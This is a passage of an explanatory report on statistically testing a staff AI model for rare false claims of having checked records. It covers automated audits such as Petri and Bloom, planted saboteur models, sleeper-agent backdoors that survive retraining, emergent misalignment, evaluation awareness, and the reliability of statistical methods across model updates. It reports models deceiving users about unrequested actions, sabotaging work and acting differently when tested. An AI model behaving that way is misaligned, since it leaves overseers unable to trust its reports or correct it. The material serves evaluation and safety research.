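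According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the program testing ACAS X controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generators, so it didn't have to set each sensor error. The researchers tested encounters involving two or three aircraft, compared ACAS X with the older system it was replacing, and reported the results to the ACAS X developers. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. It found that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from the scores which choices to make, was more efficient than tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur.

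A likely failure is more useful to an engineer than a very unlikely one, but the failure rate is the total probability of all the paths to failure, not just the most probable one. If the most probable path has a probability of 1 in a million and 50 other paths each have half that, the total is 26 in a million.

### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization suits searches with a few numerical settings and expensive simulations. Suppose that engineers want to find out when a driverless car would hit a pedestrian, and they can vary the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian steps out. Each simulation reports the smallest gap between the two. After a few runs, the engineers fit a statistical model that predicts the gap for every untried setting, μ, and the uncertainty of that prediction, σ. They next test the setting with the lowest value of

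μ − κσ

where κ controls how much they favor unexplored settings. With κ = 2, a setting with a predicted gap of 2 meters and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 1, while one with a predicted gap of 4 meters and an uncertainty of 2 scores 0. The engineers would try the second setting, add its result to the model and repeat.

This works because similar settings give similar gaps and a near miss shows that the search is getting closer to a failure. False claims offer no near misses to follow, which is the same problem they pose for path sampling. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes automated outlier search, boundary testing and adversarial testing among its methods, but its scope excludes human decision aids that don't physically act, such as the staff assistant.

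### Audits run by other models

A language model can direct the search for failures in another model. Anthropic built a tool called Petri for this. A tester supplies a short instruction, called a seed, and a model called the auditor turns it into a scenario. The auditor plays the user, writes the system prompt and makes up the results of any tool calls. If one approach doesn't produce a failure, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript. The current version has more than 170 seeds, 38 scoring dimensions and a default limit of 30 turns, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

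Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, took over Petri's development in May 2026, when version 3.0 came out (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic says an add-on called Dish runs the audit with the tested model's real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it, to make the test harder for the model to recognize.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports January results for the previous version of Petri, with 362 transcripts per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall and rarely deceived users. Grok 4 stood out for deception. It took actions nobody had requested and misrepresented them when the auditor asked, which is close to the staff assistant's failure.

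A companion tool, Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), tests for one behavior that the tester specifies. One model analyzes a description of the behavior, writes many scenarios intended to elicit it, and plays them out with the tested model. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. Gupta and colleagues call the share of conversations that score at least 7 the elicitation rate. This differs from an elicitation probability, which is defined for a single fixed input.

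Researchers used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviors, including sabotage and flattery of deluded users, with three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behavior. Their preferred judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. Petri 3.0 incorporates Bloom, and the current version also scores how realistic each scenario was and whether the model recognized that it was being tested, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*.

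### Why the share of failures found is not a failure rate

Suppose a search of the staff assistant finds no false claims in its first 100 requests, then switches to time-outs and finds 5 in every 100 requests from there on. The share of failures is 2.5% after 200 requests and 4.5% after 1,000. The assistant hasn't changed, so the increase comes entirely from the choice of inputs.

The results of published audits also depend on the scenarios chosen. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated runs across 17 scenarios that gave them an incentive for sabotage. Anthropic says that scores from its auditing tool, Petri, are mainly meaningful relative to each other, because their absolute size depends on how many seed instructions could plausibly bring out the behavior, which is "largely arbitrary". Even a relative comparison depends on the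 model that runs the audit. In one of Gupta and colleagues' tests, a planted trait raised the average score by about 6 points when Claude Opus 4.1 ran the conversations, but by only 1 point when GPT-5 did.

Anthropic's attempt to make Petri's scenarios more realistic reduced stated evaluation awareness by a median of 47% among Claude models. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because the opportunities were less prominent and some models missed them. A lower score could therefore mean that the model behaved better or that it had fewer chances to misbehave.

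### What a confirmed failure proves

One confirmed false claim proves that the assistant can make one. In Kaur's terms, if the confirmation procedure would wrongly confirm a failure 1 time in 100, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by 100. Finding no failures barely changes those odds, since a model that fails very rarely would usually give the same result.

The tester can then send the failing request again many times to estimate its elicitation probability. The original failure shouldn't count toward this estimate. If a search tries 10,000 requests once each, and every one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, it will find about 10 failures. Each of those requests has a failure rate of 100% after its single trial, but would fail only 0.1% of the time if repeated.

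A found failure can also give a lower bound on the failure rate. If inputs of a certain kind make up a share w of use and fail with probability p, the overall rate is at least w × p. For the staff assistant's time-outs, this bound is 5 in a million, half the headquarters' limit. Finding the time-outs therefore doesn't prove that the assistant is over the limit, and finding any single false claim wouldn't either.

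### When the search finds nothing

A failed search is evidence of safety only to the extent that the search would have succeeded on a bad model. Kaur, whose calculation for clean benchmarks came up earlier, extends it to any search procedure with two probabilities. The chance that the procedure elicits the failure from a bad model is q₁, and the chance that it elicits the failure from an acceptable model is q₀. After n independent clean searches, the odds that the model is bad are multiplied by

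[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

A search that finds a failure multiplies them by q₁/q₀.

Suppose an auditor persuades the staff assistant to play a clerk who has already checked everything. This trick produces a false claim 90% of the time, whether the assistant is bad or acceptable. A weaker search sends 30 plain requests, each during a simulated time-out. A bad assistant makes a false claim in 1 in 20 of these, and an acceptable one in 1 in 200. The weaker search therefore finds at least one false claim 79% of the time with the bad assistant (1 − 0.95³⁰) and 14% of the time with the acceptable one.

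| | Role-playing trick | 30 plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| q₁ (bad model) | 90% | 79% |
| q₀ (acceptable model) | 90% | 14% |
| Odds of a bad model after one clean search | unchanged | about a quarter |
| After three clean searches | unchanged | about 1/64 |
| After one search that finds a failure | unchanged | 5.6 times higher |

The trick has the higher success rate but provides no evidence about which assistant is being tested. Gupta and colleagues found something similar when they instructed models to show ten unusual traits, one trait per model. Bloom could distinguish nine of these models from the ordinary ones. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the instructed one.

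Kaur's illustrative figures show how much the gap between q₁ and q₀ matters. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one clean search cuts the odds that the model is bad to a ninth of what they were. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts if a bad model failed on 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, five clean searches together provide slightly less evidence than the single search did.

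The n in the formula counts whole searches. An expert who sends a hundred requests, basing each one on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Counting every request would make a search that found no failures look far more convincing than it is.

*Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports 160 audits of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for sabotage of code. None found egregious scheming, and in only one did the model deliberate about sabotage without prompting. If an acceptable model would never be caught and the audits were independent, the meaning of this result would depend entirely on q₁:

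| Chance that one audit catches a bad model | Odds of a bad model after 160 clean audits |
|---|---|
| 5% | cut to about 1 in 3,700 of their earlier value |
| 1% | cut to a fifth |
| 0.1% | cut by 15% |

### Planting failures to calibrate the search

To measure q₁, a tester needs models known to be bad, which developers can make by training the failure into copies of a model. They mix these with acceptable copies, and auditors search them all without knowing which is which. The share of planted failures that the auditors catch estimates q₁, and the share of acceptable models that they wrongly flag estimates q₀. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but hardly ever report the resulting rates.

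Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audits this way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. A researcher with about 2,100 transcripts from Petri identified all five correctly within two hours.

The automated audit on its own caught only one of the three saboteurs. Its scores for individual transcripts were almost always right, but averaging over thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehavior, hid the incriminating cases. The researcher found those cases by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Anyone searching for a rare failure should do the same, since averages are poor at detecting something that happens a few times in thousands.

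Five models are too few for a precise calibration. Catching three out of three gives a 95% lower bound of only 37% on q₁, and flagging neither of two benign models gives a 95% upper bound of 78% on q₀. Someone who knew there were three saboteurs and guessed at random which they were would get all five models right 1 time in 10. To claim with 95% confidence that a search catches at least 90% of such models, the tester would have to catch 29 out of 29.

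### Are planted failures easier to find?

The main objection to this method is that a planted failure may be easier to notice than a real one. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that their saboteurs were overt because nobody had trained them to hide. The sabotage also spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more places to find it. However, the audit caught even models that committed clear sabotage in fewer than 1% of replies on one set of ordinary coding tasks. That could still be up to a thousand times the rate that concerns the headquarters.

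Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, which the models don't disclose when asked. The success of a search varied greatly with the training method. Behaviors planted through synthetic documents were easier to find than those planted through demonstrations, and further training against disclosure made them harder still. So q₁ depends on how a failure was planted as well as on the search, and a tester who plants failures only by the method that makes them easiest to find will overestimate it.

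The auditors' access to the model also affects what they find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, three of four teams discovered what a model had been trained to pursue, but their techniques included examining its training data and internal activations. A headquarters that can only send prompts to a vendor's model shouldn't assume it would do as well.

Evaluation awareness causes a similar error: if the planted models don't notice the audit but an actual bad model would, the measured q₁ is too high. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how often a judge shown both an audit and real use mistook the audit for the real one. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised this rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. The rate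 of reward hacking didn't change significantly, which is mildly reassuring for that behavior.

I think planted failures are still worth using, because the alternative is to guess q₁. For the staff assistant, the developer could train some copies to make false claims only during time-outs and others only about one depot's records, using several training methods and different failure rates. The lowest detection rate among these groups would be a more cautious estimate of q₁ than the average. If the search misses most of the copies that fail rarely, then finding nothing in the real assistant is little evidence that it has no rare failures.

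### Searching first, then sampling

Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to discover a behavior and Bloom to measure how widespread it is. This gives a more systematic count, but Bloom's scenarios are also meant to bring out the behavior, so they aren't a random sample of use. A headquarters that wants a failure rate can combine search with random sampling:

1. Search by any method, and check each failure against the log.
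2. Describe the region where failures concentrate by a rule that doesn't depend on the reply, such as "the record system times out".
3. Use past requests to find the region's share of use, w.
4. Sample new requests at random inside and outside the region, and weight the two failure rates by w and 1 − w.

Suppose the tester simulates time-outs for 2,000 randomly chosen record requests and finds 100 false claims, then finds one more in 300,000 requests from outside the region. With w at 1 in 10,000, time-outs contribute 5 false claims per million requests, with a standard error of about 0.5. The other requests contribute about 3.3 per million, with a 95% upper bound of 15.8. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the part of the profile where the deliberate search found no failures.

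If the developer repairs the time-out problem, the headquarters can run a zero-failure test on both parts together. A random sample of about 299,600 requests would contain about 30 time-outs. The tester can replace those 30 with the 2,995 simulated time-outs needed to prepare for a crisis, and still pass the assistant only if it makes no false claims in the whole test. The extra trials can only make a bad assistant less likely to pass, so the consumer's risk stays at 5% or less. They make the test about 1% larger.

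The search doesn't reduce the sample size needed outside the region, because only random sampling can bound the failures the search missed. It does help the supplier by finding failures to repair. If an assistant's failure rate is at the limit, eliminating its false claims during time-outs raises its chance of passing the ordinary zero-failure test from 5% to 22%. The remaining false claims are spread thinly over ordinary lookups, where a search has little to guide it.

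## How much old test evidence survives a model update?

Suppose the staff assistant has completed 200,000 clean trials when its developer replaces the underlying model. Strictly, none of them counts toward the 299,572 the headquarters needs, because they tested a different system. But discarding them all seems wasteful if the new version behaves much like the old one. Defense programs face this problem whenever they fix a fault during a test, and they handle it with methods called reliability growth.

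### Test, find, fix, test again

In a reliability growth program, testers run a system until it fails, engineers find the cause and change the design, and testers then run the changed system. The Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), known as MIL-HDBK-189C, distinguishes a fix, which should lower the failure rate, from a repair, which only gets the system working again. When an assistant makes a false claim, resending the request is a repair, while retraining the assistant is an attempt at a fix.

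Duane noticed a pattern in such programs in 1964, when he studied aircraft accessories under development. If N(t) is the number of failures in the first t hours or trials, a plot of log N(t) against log t is roughly a straight line. That means

N(t) = λt^β

where λ sets the scale and β the trend. If β is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if β is below 1, the system is improving. Crow later turned this into a statistical model in which failures occur at random, at a rate of λβt^(β−1). Engineers call it the Crow-AMSAA model, after Crow and the Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity. It is the usual choice in US defense programs, according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a critical review of these methods.

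For F failures at trials x₁ to x_F in a test of T trials, the handbook's estimates are

β = F / Σ ln(T/xᵢ)

current rate = β × F/T

Suppose the staff assistant fails at trials 1,000, 3,000, 8,000, 20,000 and 50,000 of 100,000, and its developer makes a fix after each failure. The five logarithms add up to 12.94, so β is 5/12.94, or about 0.39. The current rate is then about 1.9 in 100,000, compared with an average of 5 in 100,000 over the whole test.

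The assistant has almost certainly improved, because a constant failure rate would produce failures this concentrated at the start only about 0.4% of the time. The size of the improvement is much less clear, since with five failures the growth model's 90% interval for the current rate runs from 0.4 to 5.5 in 100,000. Without the growth model, a tester using only the 50,000 clean trials since the last fix would get an upper bound of 6 in 100,000. The growth model therefore lowers the upper bound by less than a tenth, and it requires several more assumptions.

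The same curve predicts that the assistant will reach the headquarters' limit of 1 in 100,000 after about 290,000 trials, with two or three more failures along the way. The National Research Council's panel advised against such forecasts without comprehensive validation. It expected validation to show regularly that the models could not predict reliability beyond the very near future. The panel was more favorable to using the models to plan a test and, if their assumptions hold, to track progress.

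### What the models assume about a fix

Further testing can't improve a system indefinitely if the fixes are incomplete. Let m be the share of the initial failure rate that comes from faults the developer tries to fix, and d the average share of a fault's failure rate that a fix removes. In terms of failure rates, the handbook's limit on growth is

lowest reachable rate = initial rate × (1 − m × d)

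If the assistant starts at 10 in 100,000, with m at 0.9 and d at 0.8, the lowest reachable rate is 2.8 in 100,000, which is still too high.

Defense programs usually take d from past data or expert judgment, and the National Research Council warned that this subjectivity limits how much a projection can prove. Testers of language models can often measure d instead. If 100 of 2,000 simulated time-outs produced false claims before the fix and 10 of 2,000 did afterward, the fix removed about 90% of that fault's failure rate, so d is about 0.9. Each test needs new requests, because the developer may have trained the assistant on the old ones.

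Growth models also generally assume that only the fixes change between tests. The National Research Council gives the example of a system tested first in the cold and then in the heat, which may appear to become less reliable even though engineers have removed several faults. In its software testing handbook, CSIAC (2013), a US defense information center, advises testers not to use a growth model to assess the latest configuration if configuration changes make the model fit badly. But a poor fit would be hard to detect with only five failures.

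Most of these models were developed for hardware. According to the standards library EverySpec, an older edition of the military handbook was not meant to cover growth testing of software and included software failures only when they occurred in tests of the whole system. The National Research Council describes ordinary software faults as deterministic, so a programmer can check a fix by rerunning the failing input once. But if a request to the staff assistant has an elicitation probability of 1 in 20, a single rerun will show no failure 95% of the time even if the fix did nothing.

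### When retraining misses the fault or adds another

A fix can also suppress the failure on the tested prompts and leave the tendency in place. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Sleeper Agents* with models they had trained to misbehave when a trigger phrase appeared. They found other prompts that caused the same misbehavior and trained the models to behave well on those. The models then almost never misbehaved on prompts of that kind, but they still did when the real trigger appeared. A tester therefore can't measure a fix using only the kind of prompt the developer used to make it. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary fixes fail this way, because the researchers planted the fault deliberately.

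Retraining on one subject can also cause failures in unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect didn't appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. In another version of the experiment, the broad misbehavior appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger, so a test without the trigger would have missed it.

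Few developers would knowingly train on such data, and a 20% failure rate is easy to detect. The headquarters has to worry about much smaller side effects, because even one a ten-thousandth that size would add 2 failures per 100,000 requests, twice its limit. Broad effects can also be beneficial. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behavior. A tester therefore can't assume that an update aimed at one fault will leave the rest of the model's behavior unchanged.

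A vendor may also change a model or its standing instructions without telling customers. To detect this, the headquarters could send the assistant 200 simulated time-outs every week, which would normally produce about 10 false claims. A count of 20 or more would occur by chance in fewer than 1 week in 100 and would be a good reason to ask the vendor what had changed. But this check would not detect a tenfold increase in false claims during ordinary lookups, from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 20,000.

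### Starting again or discounting old trials

Restarting the count after every update is the simplest rule and requires no judgment about how similar the versions are, but it isn't always the most cautious. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright about an assessor who initially considers every failure probability equally likely. To be 99% sure that a system will handle its next 46 demands, the assessor needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure.

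If the system fails once and engineers fix it, starting again takes another 4,602 demands. If the assessor instead counts the failure and assumes that the fix changed nothing, the required total rises to 9,229. Even if the failure came on the last of the original demands, 4,627 would remain, which is 25 more than starting again would take.

For an upper bound on the failure rate, keeping the old evidence can instead require fewer new trials than starting over. Counting one failure raises the total number of trials the staff assistant needs from 299,572 to about 474,000. If the failure came at the end of the original test, only about 175,000 trials would remain, compared with 299,572 for a fresh start. A cautious headquarters could calculate both numbers and use the larger.

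Discounting is a compromise in which each old trial counts as a fraction of a new one. At a weight of 0.2, for example, 3,000 old clean trials count as 600 new ones. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the tester needs 2,395 new clean trials instead of 2,995. The table applies this method to an old version of the staff assistant that passed its full test.

| Weight on 299,572 old clean trials | New clean trials needed | Chance of passing if the new version is at the limit |
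|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299,572 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 239,658 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 149,786 | 22% |
| 1 | none | 100% |

Discounting old test results can hide old failures. At a weight of 0.2, five earlier false claims would count as one. It is safer to count old failures in full unless tests on new requests show that the developer has fixed their cause.

### What justifies a discount, and who can check it

The best basis for a weight is a record of how much failure rates changed in earlier updates. Suppose that they typically double or halve, so the natural logarithm of the rate moves by about 0.69. An old test with F failures measures the logarithm of the old rate with a variance of about 1/F, and the update adds a variance of 0.69², or 0.48. The old test is then worth

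weight = (1/F) / (1/F + 0.48) = 1/(1 + 0.48F)

This gives a weight of 0.17 for an old test with 10 failures and 0.02 for one with 100. A larger test measures the old version more precisely, but the added precision does little to improve an estimate for the new one. The formula doesn't apply to a test with no failures, although uncertainty about the update limits that test's value too.

Changes of this size are realistic, since more than half of the behaviors that Williams and colleagues forecast for GPT-5.4 had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 since GPT-5.2. Justifying a weight of 0.5 or more would therefore require strong evidence that the particular update was minor.

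The vendor can best provide that evidence, since it knows what it changed and may have failure rates for past releases, but it also has an interest in a high weight. The headquarters could ask for rates of the same failure, measured by the same grader, over several releases, and have an independent tester repeat some of the measurements. It could also use an independent test dataset that testers expand over time, an idea from the Department of Defense's AI test manual. Because developers can't see its prompts or train on them, similar results on two versions are better evidence that the versions behave alike.

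### Running the same prompts on both versions

A tester can compare two versions more precisely by sending both the same prompts. Suppose the headquarters sends the same 2,000 risky prompts to each version, with these invented results.

| | New version honest | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version honest | 1,880 | 20 |
| Old version fails | 60 | 40 |

The failure rate fell from 5% to 3%. Only the 80 prompts on which the versions disagree affect the difference, which is

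(60 − 20)/2,000 = 2 percentage points

with a standard error of about √80/2,000, or 0.45 points. With separate samples of 2,000 prompts for each version, the standard error would be 0.62 points, and matching the paired result would take nearly twice as many prompts.

Pairing helps here because 40 prompts caused both versions to fail. If every prompt had the same probability of eliciting a failure, both versions would fail on only about three prompts, and pairing would offer almost no advantage.

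Paired testing doesn't reduce the number of trials needed to rule out a rare new failure, either. If the new version never fails where the old one was honest, 2,000 pairs give an upper bound of about 1 in 670 on the share of prompts with a new failure. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100,000 takes 299,572 pairs, as many prompts as testing the new version from scratch. Paired tests are therefore most useful for checking known trouble spots after an update and for deciding how much weight to give the old trials.

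### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian assessor can also use old evidence as part of the prior, but few people can justify a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the least favorable prior consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose the headquarters is 80% sure that the new version fails in at most 1 in a million requests, because the old version did well and the update seemed minor. The least favorable prior puts that 80% at exactly 1 in a million and the other 20% just above the limit of 1 in 100,000. After n clean trials, the odds that the new version meets the limit are at least

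(0.8/0.2) × (0.999999/0.99999)ⁿ

A probability of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 173,000 clean trials. If the headquarters is only 50% sure at the start, it needs about 327,000, more than the ordinary zero-failure test requires. The number of trials needed therefore depends heavily on the initial belief, and the 95% is only as reliable as the reasons for that belief.

A single failure would reduce the guaranteed probability to zero in this example. The stated belief allows the whole 80% to be the probability that the version never fails, and one failure rules that possibility out. Salako and Muhammad show that the assessor can avoid this only by stating more beliefs, including some confidence that the failure rate is low but not zero. They also cite work in which small departures from independent trials significantly affected the results.

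Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply the method to a new system believed to be better than the old one. They note that engineers have long made such arguments for hardware, but that software brings its own difficulties.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through the example of a driverless car that has completed up to 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure. The assessor wants to know whether the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios, and is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, partly because adverse scenarios make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, a weight of 0.12.

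The confidence figures in the example look too high. With 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, a prior that satisfies every stated belief gives a confidence of about 85%, while the article reports about 90% as the worst case. But with that prior, the 1,000 winter scenarios would replace about 160 summer ones, so the conclusion that old evidence should get a low weight still holds.

This method is harder to apply to a new model. Weather records support the belief that summer is no worse than winter, but no comparable record shows that a retrained model is no worse than its predecessor. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car's software fixed and leave updates to future work. Their method is therefore better suited to moving an unchanged assistant to a new office than to replacing the model in the same office.

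The headquarters could also limit the harm while it collects new evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a staged approach for driverless cars, starting with limited operation and expanding it as safe use strengthens the conservative predictions. Similarly, a few officers could use the new version of the assistant while everyone else kept the old one, for which the old evidence is still valid.

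### Which part of the system changed

Besides its model, the staff assistant has a system prompt, tools such as the connection to the record system, and a collection of documents it retrieves text from. According to the military handbook, strictly speaking, any design change creates a new configuration, but for practical purposes a system is new only if its failure rate is obviously different. That rule doesn't help with rare failures, because even a fivefold increase from 1 in 100,000 would produce only about five failures in 100,000 trials.

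It is more useful to ask which requests the change could affect.

| What changed | Old trials that still count in full | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | None | All kinds of request |
| System prompt | None, because every request now comes with different instructions | All kinds of request |
| Tools | Requests that neither use the changed tool nor include its description | Requests that use the tool, including when it fails |
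| Retrieval data | Requests that still retrieve the same text | Requests that retrieve new or altered text |

Suppose a new connection to the record system returns an empty list when it times out, where the old one returned an error message. The assistant might mistake the empty list for a completed check. If its instructions are otherwise identical, the change affects only the tenth of requests that involve a record, so the headquarters can retest with 29,956 of those. But developers often put tool descriptions in the system prompt. If they rewrite the description too, the input changes for every request, and old trials on requests that don't involve a record no longer count in full.

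Good records make it easier to see which tests a change affects. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes annotating a safety argument so that software can flag any evidence that a change makes suspect. For the assistant, this would mean recording the versions of the model, system prompt, tools and documents with each test result. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also suggests using change-control records and impact assessments as evidence that an update is adequate. These records and assessments show what the developer changed and how carefully, but not how the update changed the assistant's behavior.

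### Testing time and release dates

Among the models that Williams and colleagues studied, OpenAI released three successors to GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026, or about one every ten weeks. At the assistant's normal workload, a test that needed 299,572 live requests would take more than 15 weeks, so it would not finish before the next version arrived. In ten weeks, the assistant would handle about 192,000 requests, enough for an upper bound of 1.6 in 100,000 if all were clean.

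Replaying past requests is much faster. If each reply takes ten seconds and the tester runs 100 requests at a time, the whole test takes a little over eight hours. Two-stage grading would add about 55 hours of a clerk's time, if the grader works as well on the new model. Starting again is clearly better for this assistant, because discounting the old trials at a weight of 0.2 would save less than two hours of computing and raise the chance of accepting a version at the limit from 5% to 9%.

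Old evidence is more valuable when new trials are slow or expensive, for example when they need human participants or take an agent several hours each. It is also more valuable when the limit is stricter. Testing the assistant against a limit of 1 in 20 million would take about 69 days on the same equipment, nearly all of the ten weeks before the next release. The headquarters could reduce this time pressure by requiring the vendor to keep the tested version available until its replacement has passed.

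## What would a complete test plan look like?

Before the first trial, the headquarters should write the rules for deciding whether a new version of the staff assistant has passed. The plan below is an illustration. A real headquarters would take its numbers from its own logs.

### The claim and the samples behind it

The headquarters starts by drafting the claim it hopes to make at the end.

| Part of the claim | In this plan |
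|---|---|
| Failure | The reply states or implies that the assistant checked a record that the log shows it never opened |
| Trial | One request that involves a record, with its reply |
| Profile | Last year's record requests, replayed with the record system in its original state |
| Rate | At most 1 in 10,000 record requests, which is 1 in 100,000 of all requests |
| Confidence | 95%, including doubt about the grader |
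| Version | One fixed combination of model, system prompt, tools, documents and temperature |

The deliberate search for failures comes first and has its own time limit, here two weeks. It may reveal conditions that need a separate test, such as time-outs, and the developer can repair the failures it finds before freezing the version to be tested. Requests from the search don't count toward the failure rate and can't reappear in the random sample. The search ends at its time limit so that nobody cuts the sample to extend it.

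The search also supplies known false claims for checking the grader. People have to find these by comparing replies with the log, because if the grader had already flagged them all, its sensitivity would look perfect.

To keep the overall risk at 5%, this plan allows 2.5% for the bound on the grader's sensitivity and 2.5% for the clean run itself. If the grader catches all of 60 known false claims, its sensitivity is at least

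0.025^(1/60) ≈ 94%

and the number of clean trials required is about

ln(1/0.025) / (0.94 × 0.0001) ≈ 39,200

compared with 29,956 for a perfect grader at the full 5%. The headquarters rounds this up to 40,000. By the same calculation, the separate test of time-outs, with its limit of 1 in 1,000, grows from 2,995 requests to about 4,000.

| Part of the plan | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Two weeks | Find risky conditions and examples |
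| Known false claims | 60 | Measure the grader's sensitivity |
| Random record requests, one per conversation | 40,000 | Test the limit in ordinary use |
| Simulated time-outs, each with a different request | 4,000 | Test the limit in a crisis |
| Random requests that involve no record | 3,000 | Check that they don't produce the failure |
| Unflagged replies that a clerk reads | 3,000 | Look for gross blind spots in the grader |

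The assistant fails if clerks confirm a false claim in any sample. The developer may then repair it and try once more with new requests. A second attempt raises the chance of accepting a version whose failure rate is at the limit from 5% to nearly 10%, so the plan allows no third attempt and headquarters reports both results.

Under these rules, an assistant with failure rates one-tenth of the two limits would still fail the test about 55% of the time. The supplier should know this before signing the contract, while both sides can still agree to a longer test that allows one or two failures.

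### Ten kinds of failure at once

The headquarters probably cares about other failures too, such as sending a message without permission or reporting unfinished work as done. Suppose it lists ten failures, each with a limit of 1 in 1,000. Graders can score the same transcripts for all ten, so it doesn't need a separate sample for each.

It does need a larger sample if it wants a separate verdict on each failure. With 2,995 trials, a failure type exactly at its limit has a 5% chance of not appearing. If all ten were at the limit and occurred independently, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of them looked acceptable. To keep the total risk at 5%, the tester can allow each type 0.5%:

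ln(0.005) / ln(0.999) ≈ 5,300 clean trials for each type

This is 77% more than for one failure type, and it works even if the failures tend to occur together.

The correction is unnecessary if the assistant must avoid all ten failures to pass. The tester can then count any of the ten as the same failure, and 2,995 clean transcripts bound the combined rate, which can't be lower than the rate of any one type. But this test is easier to fail. An assistant that committed each failure once in 100,000 trials, a hundredth of the limit, would fail it 26% of the time. With separate verdicts, the assistant would have only a 5% chance of failing on each type, and failing on one would not affect the other nine verdicts.

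The list of failures has to be final before anyone reads the transcripts. If a grader notices an eleventh kind of failure during the test, the headquarters can investigate it, but it needs a new sample to estimate the rate without bias.

### Looking at the results before the end

Testers can check results as they arrive without making a bad assistant more likely to pass, provided that the first failure ends the test. The assistant can pass only by completing the planned number of trials without a failure, however often testers check.

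Continuing the test after a failure makes it more likely that an assistant passes when it shouldn't. Suppose the headquarters extends the test after each failure until the ordinary 95% bound falls below the limit. An assistant exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing with no failures. If the headquarters allows up to three extensions, its overall chance of passing rises to about 11%. With unlimited extensions, it is certain to pass eventually.

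*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) shows the same effect in simulated rankings of language models. When all six models were equally good, two ordinary methods had error rates of 3.3% and 3.6% at a single planned look, and became unreliable only when the researchers checked the results repeatedly.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that they are all correct at once. Howard and colleagues' *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) explains how these sequences correspond to sequential tests. With either method, the tester can stop at any time, for any reason.

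The simplest construction, in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), divides the permitted error δ among the looks. The look after n trials gets

6δ / (π²n²)

and these amounts add up to δ even over an endless test. The article combines them with Hoeffding's inequality, under which a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 2.4 billion clean trials. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a narrower formula, but a tester shouldn't rely on it for an open-ended test. Each time the sample doubles, the formula allows a further error of δ, δ/2, δ/3 and so on, and that series has no finite sum.

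For rare failures, it is better to split the allowed error according to the number of failures so far. The tester can allow 2.5% for passing with none, 1.25% for passing with one, and half the previous amount for each further failure, so the total never exceeds 5%. With a perfect grader and a limit of 1 in 10,000, the requirements are as follows.

| Failures so far | Trials needed, one planned look | Trials needed, any number of looks |
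|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | about 36,900 |
| 1 | about 47,400 | about 63,800 |
| 2 | about 63,000 | about 90,000 |

The replay in this plan takes just over an hour with 100 requests running at once, so the headquarters can wait for the result. Confidence sequences are more useful after release, because monitoring has no planned end.

### Monitoring as further test evidence

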